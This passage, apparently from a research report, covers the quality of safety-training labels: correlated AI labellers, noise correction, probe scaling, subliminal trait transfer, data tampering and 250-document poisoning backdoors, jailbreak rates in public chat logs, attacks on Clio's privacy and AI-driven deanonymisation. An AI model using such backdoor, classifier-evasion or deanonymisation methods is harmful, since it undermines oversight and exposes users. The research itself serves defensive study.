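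Choosing models from different companies lowered the average correlation between two models only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46. The Dawid–Skene method of weighting votes did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7% compared with 72.0%, because it estimates accuracy from agreement and so overrates models that make the same errors.

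People's errors also overlap, but apparently less than models' do. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

The main weakness of this evidence is that many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people may have a defensible reading. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. On a set of preference pairs with clearer right answers, they were worth 2.0. The models' vote was right on 92.7% of those pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

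*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety classifiers with human labels on answers from models under attack. For some types of request, the classifiers agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Overall they did little better than chance, but they were older classifiers, and the test was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Yang and colleagues found that seven classifiers, including more recent ones, all missed more unsafe answers when a message was hidden in the first letters of lines or sentences.

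### What a dataset loses with its disputed items

Discarding items that models disagree on makes the remaining labels look cleaner, but it changes what the dataset contains. In the example with easy and hard items, hard items make up 20% of the original pool but only 9% of those that pass the four-of-five rule, and about a quarter of the hard items that pass have the wrong label. A classifier trained on this data learns from few hard items, many of them mislabelled, and a test set filtered the same way is unlikely to expose the problem.

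*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how much selection can improve a score. The researchers kept only the 41 of 100 request types on which the classifiers had done best. Average accuracy rose from either 53% or 57% (the paper gives both) to 70%, although the classifiers had not changed. The selection makes comparisons between attacks more reliable, as intended, but it also removes the requests for which better classifiers are most needed.

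Discarding disputed answers can remove data mostly from one kind of material. Yang and colleagues keep these answers under a third label, "disputed", which applies to 465 of their 37,660 answers (1.2%). Of the 465, 365 come from two of the 21 methods of disguising a request, both of which involve encoded text. Disputed answers make up between 10% and 14% of the data for those two methods and about 0.3% for the others. Discarding them would have made the benchmark weaker on this kind of attack. The benchmark's main scores leave them out, but other researchers can study them because the team publishes them with their label.

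DT-Guard's "Borderline" label serves a similar purpose, but it records only that one model changed its answer. Disagreement among models is also a poor substitute for disagreement among people. The correlation between the two was 0.30 in Kohli's data. A filter based on models' votes can therefore keep an item that the public disagrees about, with a label that suggests consensus.

### Direct comparisons with human labels

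Researchers usually check an AI labeller by having people label a small sample of the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two annotators labelled each of 90 answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the AI labeller and the annotators, and 0.76 between annotators. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that, on 80 examples, its AI labellers agreed with three annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. These samples are too small to show that people and models are equally reliable. With 90 items, a kappa of 0.76 is uncertain by about 0.14 either way.

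Agreement can be higher when the rules are clear. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that combines images and text, found that GPT-4o rated the severity of harm the same as the majority of annotators in 93.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.90.

AI labellers look less reliable for mental health. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged 100 simulated counselling dialogues. The AI labeller agreed with them 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. All the dialogues came from harmful categories, which inflates percentage agreement. The low kappa suggests that the labeller was much worse at recognising the few that were not harmful.

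AI labellers can also miss subtle harm. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an AI labeller's verdicts with those of two safety experts on 270 answers and found 86.7% agreement. The labeller missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 unsafe answers, so the labeller missed about 13% of them. The paper gives the miss rate as one violation in ten, but 26 is 9.6% of all 270 answers, including the safe ones.

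In other cases, models label harmless answers as harmful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that they overrate the harmfulness of answers that promise harmful instructions ("Sure, here is a step-by-step guide") and then provide none. Tone can also affect their judgements. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which starting an answer with an apology shifted models' preferences by up to 98%. A developer who trains a chatbot on such labels may teach it to apologise rather than to avoid harm. Models may also favour answers from related models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own company. They tested this on exam questions rather than safety labels, and with exam questions, shared errors produce the effect automatically.

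Models disagree most on questions where no one is obviously doing wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested six models on violence and crime, and on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The share of advice questions that a model labelled safe ranged from 13% for Google's Gemma to 81% for Meta's Llama. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice itself unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot should not give any, while the other five labelled less of it unsafe. A developer who switched labelling models would in effect be applying a different safety policy.

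The same study translated each exchange into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. A consistent labeller should give every version the same verdict. Claude Haiku's safety verdicts matched across languages 94% of the time for violence but only 80% for advice. Some of the mismatches may come from machine translation errors, and without human labels the study cannot show which verdict was right.

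Agreement between AI models and people does not consistently drop outside English. *IndicSafe* found a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and annotators on 3,000 answers in South Asian languages, using four labels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which used only "safe" and "unsafe" for its main comparison, found 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. Much of the difference may come from the number of labels. In BabelSafe, agreement in English was one to three points above the average, and agreement in Chinese was slightly higher than in English. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, because BabelSafe had only 20 items of each type per language. All of its languages also have plenty of digital text, so the result is weak evidence about a language such as Hausa.

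### When human labels come from a chatbot

All these comparisons assume that people produced the human labels themselves, but annotators who work online can paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated from keystrokes and the finished text that 33% to 46% had used a chatbot. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants on an online research platform said they had used a chatbot to help answer open-ended survey questions.

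Both figures are for writing tasks. A chatbot saves less effort when the task is to click "safe" or "unsafe", so the rate of chatbot use in safety labelling could be much lower. That rate is also harder to measure, because a click leaves no text to analyse. Hidden test questions catch people who click at random, but they can miss people who use a chatbot, because the chatbot will usually answer correctly.

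Even moderate chatbot use by human annotators would distort a check of an AI labeller against their labels. Suppose annotators who work unaided agree with the AI labeller 70% of the time, and a third of annotators submit answers from a chatbot that agrees with it 95% of the time. Measured agreement would be 78%, and the AI labeller would look better than it is. The annotators who used the chatbot would also share its mistakes, so adding more of them would do less to correct errors.

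### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence another model through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of its answers before training and in more than 60% afterwards.

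The team then repeated the experiment with a model that had become harmful after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from a normal model.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, when two models share a starting point, a small enough training step on one model's output moves the other towards it, whatever the output is about. This suggests that the signal is a statistical trace of a particular model and not a hidden meaning that another reader could find. Putting the numbers in a prompt, without any training, did not transfer the trait. They caution that their tasks were artificial and that they don't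 know which traits can spread this way.

This evidence suggests that DT-Guard is at low risk, because it trains a Qwen model on explanations from GLM-5.1, which has a different starting point. A company has more reason to worry if it uses one version of its model to write training data for another version with the same starting point. The experiments used model-written text, so they are weaker evidence about one-word labels. Since inspecting the content would not reveal the problem, developers need records of exactly which model produced each item.

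## Training experiments on label quantity, errors and tampering

Training the same model on different versions of a dataset can show how much harm faulty labels do, but only if the versions differ in one respect, such as the number of labels or the share that are wrong. Deleting suspicious pairs also shrinks the dataset, so a careful team trains another model on data with the same number of pairs deleted at random. Even two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so a small gap between single runs is weak evidence that the labels caused it.

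### Random errors and patterned errors

Some of the effect of wrong labels follows from arithmetic. Suppose that careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that random slips reverse a share $e$ of all labels. A label then favours A either because someone preferred A and made no slip, or because someone preferred B and did:

$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the preference rate in the data is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model learns a score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds, so the gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

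The formula can also be written as

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random slips therefore shrink every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, which is 0.6 in this example. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the answer people prefer still gets most of the labels on average. When a choice is close, an error rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels needed to tell which answer people prefer by about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

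However, more labels do not restore the size of the gap. With 20% of labels reversed, the gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, even if everyone prefers the same answer. As a result, if a developer adds safety scores to helpfulness scores, a helpful but dangerous answer may win more often than it should.

Patterned errors can do more damage than random errors, with far fewer wrong labels. Suppose that pairs about self-harm make up 2% of a dataset, and that annotators misread the rules and reverse 60% of the labels on them. Only 1.2% of all labels are wrong, but on this subject an answer that should be preferred 90% of the time is preferred only 42% of the time. The reward model learns to score the worse answer higher, and extra labels from the same annotators only make it more confident in that ranking. Its average accuracy hardly changes, so a developer has to check each subject separately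 to notice the problem.

This assumes that a model averages over many similar pairs. A model can also memorise individual wrong labels, which the formula does not cover.

### Sending people to the doubtful labels

When errors cluster, annotators who check labels at random waste most of their time. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which pairs people should label. The team, mostly at Microsoft, had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then sorted the pairs by how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one.

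At the top of this list, the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose much higher than the one it rejected, and the team keeps GPT-4o's label. At the very bottom, the rejected answer scores much higher. These labels contradict the pattern in GPT-4o's other labels, so the program reverses them automatically. People label the pairs just above these, where the rejected answer scores higher by a smaller margin. The team then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels it trusts most, and sorts the pairs again.

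On HH-RLHF, the method raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs (roughly 9,600). Human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only about a sixteenth as much per label. When the team started from the weaker GPT-4o mini and ran five rounds without human labels, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% with human labels. The method evidently needs people to supply information the AI labeller lacks.

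Those "human" labels came from the existing HH-RLHF dataset, but Xu and colleagues altered them first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed the 25% it disagreed with, and treated the result as correct in every experiment. They were trying to correct errors, unlike researchers who add errors on purpose.

To test the repair, the team used DPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each version of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its answers with those the model gave before preference training. The trained model won 51.0% of comparisons when trained on the original labels, 55.7% on the altered labels, 58.1% on labels from the sorting method, and 49.2% on GPT-4o's labels alone.

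The result does not mean that a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, because people can disagree about which answer is better. If nine in ten people prefer answer A, even a perfect reward model will disagree with one label in ten. Reversing those labels erases the minority opinion and makes the labels easier for any reward model to predict, which probably inflates the 89.6% accuracy. Claude also judged helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity together, so the higher win rate may not mean the answers were safer.

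### Correcting for errors with a few clean labels

A developer can also leave wrong labels in place and correct for them in training. If the error rate is known, the flip formula works backwards:

$$p = \frac{p' - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.2}{0.6} = 0.9$$

The correction requires an accurate estimate of $e$. A developer who believed that 10% of labels were wrong when 20% were would recover a preference of 0.80. A single rate for the whole dataset is also unrealistic, because annotators make more mistakes on borderline answers than on obvious ones.

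Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each answer: the chance $\mu$ that someone marked a good answer as bad, and the chance $\nu$ that someone marked a bad one as good. They need a small set of clean labels for this. A program adjusts its estimates until the corrected labels in the main dataset resemble the clean labels on similar texts. For an answer marked good, the training penalty then becomes

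$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{good}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where $\ell_{\text{good}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bad}}$ are the ordinary penalties for the two possible labels. A matching formula covers answers marked bad. Pan and colleagues prove that, if the estimated rates are right and add up to less than 1, the errors cancel out on average.

To test the method, the team treated the original labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and two other datasets as correct. It kept 5% of them as the clean set and introduced errors into the rest, with a different error rate for each answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model trained without correction explained 65% of the variation in the correct labels. Correcting with one error rate for the whole dataset raised this to 69%, and estimating a separate rate for each answer raised it to 80%. The best of 20 rival methods reached 77%.

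Pan and colleagues then used reward models trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data to train two chatbots, and measured how safely the chatbots behaved on three tests. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, FFT covers falsehoods, unfairness and toxic language, and DAN contains prompts that people have used to get round safeguards. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

| Chatbot | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
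|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| | Best rival method | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | No correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| | Best rival method | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

This is better evidence about safety than a reward model's accuracy, because it measures what the chatbots did. But the comparison leaves out a chatbot trained with the original labels, so it does not show how much of the damage the correction undid. It also does not show whether the safer chatbots refused more harmless requests. The team used a rule to create the errors, which may not resemble the mistakes real annotators make.

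The method also needs labels on single answers rather than preference pairs, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. The clean set can be small, since on one of the other datasets about 60% of the clean labels, or 3% of the data, gave most of the benefit. A developer would still have to choose those items carefully, because if experts labelled only the hardest cases, their labels might misrepresent the errors in the rest of the data.

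### How many labels a safety probe needs

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how adding labels affects safety probes. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. It takes much less compute to run than a separate safety classifier, but every new model needs its own probe. Wu, at the University of Washington, and Wei, at Anthropic, wanted to predict how well a probe would perform before anyone collected the labels for it.

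They found public datasets unfit for this purpose. On many of the 26 they tried, a probe either came close to its best performance with only 32 labels or was still improving when the labels ran out. They could check 14 of the datasets to see whether vocabulary gave the answer away. A program that only counted how often each word appeared did much better than chance on all 14 and almost perfectly on some. A probe can score well on such data by recognising words such as "bomb" without recognising a harmful request. None of the 14 had enough examples to train on 100,000 labels.

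Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of between 1 and 2 million examples each. The examples come in pairs that are identical except for the text that decides the label. For instance, one pair has a harmful request about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes and a harmless version about "stage money".

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
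| Truth | The answer in a factual statement | A public database of facts |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim, which the assistant accepts, is true | The same database |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown with a text | Four older safety datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF and AEGIS2.0 |
| General harm | A few words of a request | Claude wrote a harmful and a harmless version |
| Jailbreak | The same words, inside a prompt meant to defeat safeguards | The general harm pairs |
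| Prompt injection | The same words, inside an email, web page or other text that an agent reads | The general harm pairs |

Three of the six datasets depend on Claude's requests, so they are not independent tests. An automatic check flagged the labels in about 5% of the general harm pairs as doubtful, mostly because the harmful version seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept those pairs. The policy dataset takes its labels from its sources.

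They trained probes on 20 open models, using between 32 and a million labels. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. For a model with $N$ billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and $D$ labels, the error roughly follows

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

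$E(N)$ is a floor that more labels cannot lower. For the more elaborate of two probes, tested on true and false statements with the Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and $B$ is 3,400. The formula then gives these errors for the model with about 7 billion parameters:

| Labels | 32 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

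Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels cuts the error by more than half, but going from 100,000 to a million barely reduces it. Changing the model can still help. With a million labels, the measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. The largest model also needed only 240 labels to get halfway from the error from guessing to its minimum error, while the smallest needed 8,200.

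A second probe, which reads the activations at only one point, has a higher floor but approaches it with fewer labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it was the better choice with fewer than about 9,100 labels. A safety team with few labels may therefore do better with this simpler design.

The formula's constants differ between tasks and model families, so a team has to measure several small models before it can make a prediction. The formula fitted the policy dataset less well, and Wu and Wei suspect that noisier labels were the reason. They did not vary the error rate directly, so the experiments do not show how many extra labels would make up for a given error rate.

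### Tampering with training data

Someone who tampers with a dataset can place errors where they do the most damage. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Reversing the labels on a small, deliberately chosen subset substantially lowered the models' safety scores but hardly changed their scores on ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only chat quality would have missed the damage. Removing a small number of the worst pairs raised the safety scores.

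The amount of tampering needed to mislead a model depends on the type of tampering. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that someone who adds new preference pairs may need a large number of them, and work in which reversing a small number of existing labels was enough.

The best-known result concerns the web pages and other documents from which a model first learns language, before any safety training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. In this case, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and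 academic researchers.

The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. According to Anthropic's account of the study, 100 planted documents did not reliably affect a model of any size, but 250 did. The number of planted documents, rather than their share of the training text, predicted whether the attack succeeded. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and about 0.0035% for the smallest, trained on the standard amount of text for its size.

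The study undermines the assumption that a very large dataset dilutes a few bad documents until they are harmless. It does not show that 250 documents could make a deployed chatbot dangerous. The backdoor it tested produced gibberish, which is a much less serious failure than help with a crime. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a backdoor that gets round safeguards, and that a planted behaviour would also have to survive a model's later training.

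Random checks are a weak defence against tampering that involves so few labels. If someone reversed 250 labels in a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, a reviewer who inspected 1,000 random pairs would typically see one or two of them, and would have about a one in five chance of seeing none. The same sample would also contain well over a hundred ordinary mistakes, if these are as common as Gemini's verdicts suggested. Software that flags labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data may also miss tampered labels that are consistent with one another.

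Good provenance records narrow the search for tampered data. A developer who knows who supplied, labelled and later changed each item can check a sample from every supplier, annotator and topic, including work done by outside labelling companies. If one source looks suspicious, the developer can train a model without it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A digital fingerprint of the approved file shows whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the original labels were honest. Having several annotators label the same item independently makes it harder for one dishonest annotator to decide the result. Test labels from a separate team are less likely to have the same faults as the training labels.

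Developers have less control over web documents because they cannot vet everyone who publishes online. They can record where and when they collected each page and limit how much they take from any one source. They also need to look for backdoors in the finished model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find one, since the models in the joint study behaved normally until the trigger phrase appeared in their input.

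### From small open models to the largest systems

None of these teams trained a leading commercial system. The flip formula describes only the labels, so patterned errors are a concern at any model size. Other results depend more on model size. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues used reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show a trend.

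Pan and colleagues tested reward models of up to 70 billion parameters, and their results suggest that size alone does not make up for label errors. A Llama reward model with 70 billion parameters explained 67% of the variation in the correct PKU-SafeRLHF labels without correction, while one with 8 billion explained 78% with correction. The benefit of correction shrank slightly as the Llama models grew, and by about a third as the Qwen models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters, so it may be smaller still in the largest systems. The chatbots in the safety tests had only 8 billion parameters.

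Wu and Wei offer the strongest basis for extrapolation because they tested their predictions. They fitted formulas to a family's smaller models and predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This supports forecasts for the next size up, but not for a system many times larger. The models they used had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In a limited check on assistant versions of Qwen2.5, probes made fewer errors at every size. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word, and it is unclear whether the formula should count all of them or only those used.

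The number of planted documents needed for an attack stayed about the same as model size grew more than twentyfold, but Anthropic says it is unclear whether this holds beyond 13 billion parameters. If it does, larger models will be easier to attack, because developers train them on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant 250 documents.

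## Real conversations as safety data, and the privacy rules on them

Logs of ordinary chatbot use contain requests that no researcher thought to test for and bad answers that nobody was trying to provoke. Few open safety datasets include such logs, because running a popular chatbot is expensive and the companies that run them have commercial and privacy reasons not to share their logs.

### Three public collections

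For *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models through two chatbots on Hugging Face. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement on how the team would collect, use and share their data, then confirm in a second window that the team could publish it. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details in at least ten languages. The team also replaced each visitor's IP address with a code, which it published along with the visitor's country and state. The same address always gets the same code, so researchers can link conversations that probably came from one person.

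*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller, labelled set of opening prompts that people typed into a demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The researchers labelled the prompts themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because the prompts might still contain personal details.

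| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,039,785 conversations | 1,000,000 conversations | 10,166 opening prompts |
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 | Two weeks in spring 2023 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 25 models, mostly Vicuna | Vicuna |
| Consent | Agreement and second confirmation | Terms of use | Notice on the website |
| Unsafe share | 10.5% of user messages | 5.4% of conversations | 7.1% of prompts |

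The last row mixes different units and methods, so it can't be used to rank the collections. Within WildChat, the result also depends on the classifier. One flagged 8.1% of user messages and another flagged 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. The 10.5% figure includes every message that at least one of them flagged. Under the second classifier's categories, 88.5% of the toxic messages were sexual, so a large collection can still hold few examples of other harms. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a classifier flagged 33,968 conversations as sexual and only 863 for self-harm.

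All three collections overrepresent people interested in AI. Zhao and colleagues expect that many of their users worked in technology or found the site through Reddit, and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. About 53% of their messages are in English, and the United States, Russia and China had the most users. Zheng and colleagues describe their users as mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, with more adversarial and explicit prompts than in ordinary use. The collections include few people who use a chatbot only inside a company's software or a phone app.

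Not all the traffic is human conversation. Some groups of LMSYS prompts follow a single template and probably came from scripts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. It removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 of those conversations, or about 218 each. It also found huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period and limited its analysis to conversations before September 2024.

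### What real prompts add to written tests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular sets of harmful requests. Measured by shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. Measured by meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

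Requests for bombs can be expected to differ from requests for cover letters, and the paper concludes only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They could still be close to what real attackers write. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks. According to the paper, no such collection exists, and creating one is more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

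ToxicChat provides more direct evidence that the difference matters for safety. Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on different data and tested it on prompts from ToxicChat. It detected 37% of the toxic prompts after training on six older datasets combined, drawn largely from sources other than chatbot users, and 69% after training on about 5,000 ToxicChat prompts. For jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safeguards, the figures were 5% and 84%. Some of the advantage comes from training and testing on prompts from the same website, so the classifier might do less well on another chatbot's traffic.

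Logs also show which attacks people use. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most common jailbreak prompts, many copied word for word from the internet. Depending on the prompt, 16% to 71% of uses produced a reply flagged as toxic.

Raw jailbreak success rates from logs are a poor way to compare models, because users ask each model different things. Zheng and colleagues therefore took 50 jailbreak conversations from their logs and tried them all on several models from 2023. Llama 2 gave flagged answers to 16% of them, GPT-4 to 34%, and Alpaca, which had no safety training, to 74%.

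Researchers who want to study ordinary failures have to select conversations differently. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat after excluding those tagged as adversarial or explicit and those in which the model immediately refused. That sample suits a study of bad answers to well-meaning users, but it would greatly understate misuse.

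### How developers study their own logs

AI companies hold far more conversations than any public collection does. They typically run classifiers over these conversations and let authorised staff read some of those flagged. When users send millions of messages a day, staff can practically read only a small share. Reviewers may also see distressing material or read users' conversations out of curiosity. The classifiers are built to detect only the kinds of harm their makers specified.

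Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's attempt to find unexpected patterns without having staff read the conversations. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked front door. Clio processes the conversation as follows:

1. A model writes a short description of the request, leaving out names and other private details. The software also records facts such as the language and the number of turns.
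2. Another model converts the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm groups it with similar descriptions, perhaps about lost keys and broken locks.
3. The software discards groups with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details.
5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information.
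6. The software arranges the groups under broader headings, and analysts explore them on a map or in a list.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private information. They estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about 49 US dollars.

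Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. The conversations looked harmless individually but formed a pattern together. Anthropic also used Clio to find subjects on which its safety classifiers flagged too many or too few conversations. Clio discards small groups of conversations to protect individuals' privacy, but this can also hide a single dangerous user, so it cannot replace checks on individual conversations.

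Findings about how people use chatbots vary with the conversations studied and the method used, as comparisons with public collections show. Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found many conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that test a model's limits, and many requests in WildChat for prompts to use with image generators. They estimated that coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in every collection they examined. Zhao and colleagues, who used a different classifier on 1,000 English conversations, estimated 6.7% for WildChat.

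Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system that contained synthetic medical conversations. By adding conversations, they made the published summaries reveal a targeted user's illness in up to 65% of cases, even when they knew only the person's age, gender and one symptom. They did not attack Anthropic's live system, where an outsider would have to insert conversations into much heavier traffic.

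This risk became more relevant in August 2026, when Anthropic let outside researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from the pilot. Anthropic reported that independent testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, might plant conversations to target a person.

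### Retention and training choices

In 2024, Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default. In August 2025, it announced new consumer terms under which users choose whether to allow such training. OpenAI already trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out. The table gives both companies' consumer policies as of late 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
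|---|---|---|
| Training | The user chooses | Allowed unless the user turns it off |
| Ordinary conversations | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise removed within 30 days of deletion | Kept until the user deletes them, then removed within 30 days |
| Flagged conversations | Text for up to two years, classifier scores for up to seven | Longer than 30 days where security or the law requires it |

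Anthropic's terms let it use flagged conversations to train systems that detect misuse, even if the user had refused ordinary training. Both companies had separate terms for business customers and did not train on those customers' data by default.

### Identifying people from redacted text

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if it describes someone's work in detail. In the best-studied case, Anthropic published 1,250 interview transcripts in December 2025, with some details redacted. An AI interviewer had asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs about their use of AI at work.

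Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model with web search to look for publications that scientists had described in interviews. Of the 125 transcripts, 24 mentioned published work. The model reported very high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, but a paper with several authors only narrowed the possibilities. Each attempt cost less than 50 US cents and took about four minutes.

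Li notified Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested withdrawing the data and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told the general workforce participants that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them, so some may reasonably have expected anonymity.

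Two later studies tried more of the transcripts:

| Study | Transcripts tried | Accepted matches | How the researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, January 2026 | 24 scientists | 6 | By hand, against publications |
| Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 33 scientists | 9 | By hand, against academic profiles |
| Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 participants | 43 | By repeating the search |

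The matches probably overlap, so their counts should not be added together. None of the studies had a list of the participants' real names. In the second study, the model named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's profile. Lermen and colleagues say the other nine cannot be fully verified.

Wen and Li accepted a match if the model returned the same name in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two. This removes lucky guesses but not mistakes that the model repeats. The 43 matches amount to 3.4% of the transcripts. The true share that can be matched to a person could be lower if some matches are wrong, or higher if a better-equipped attacker could find people the search missed.

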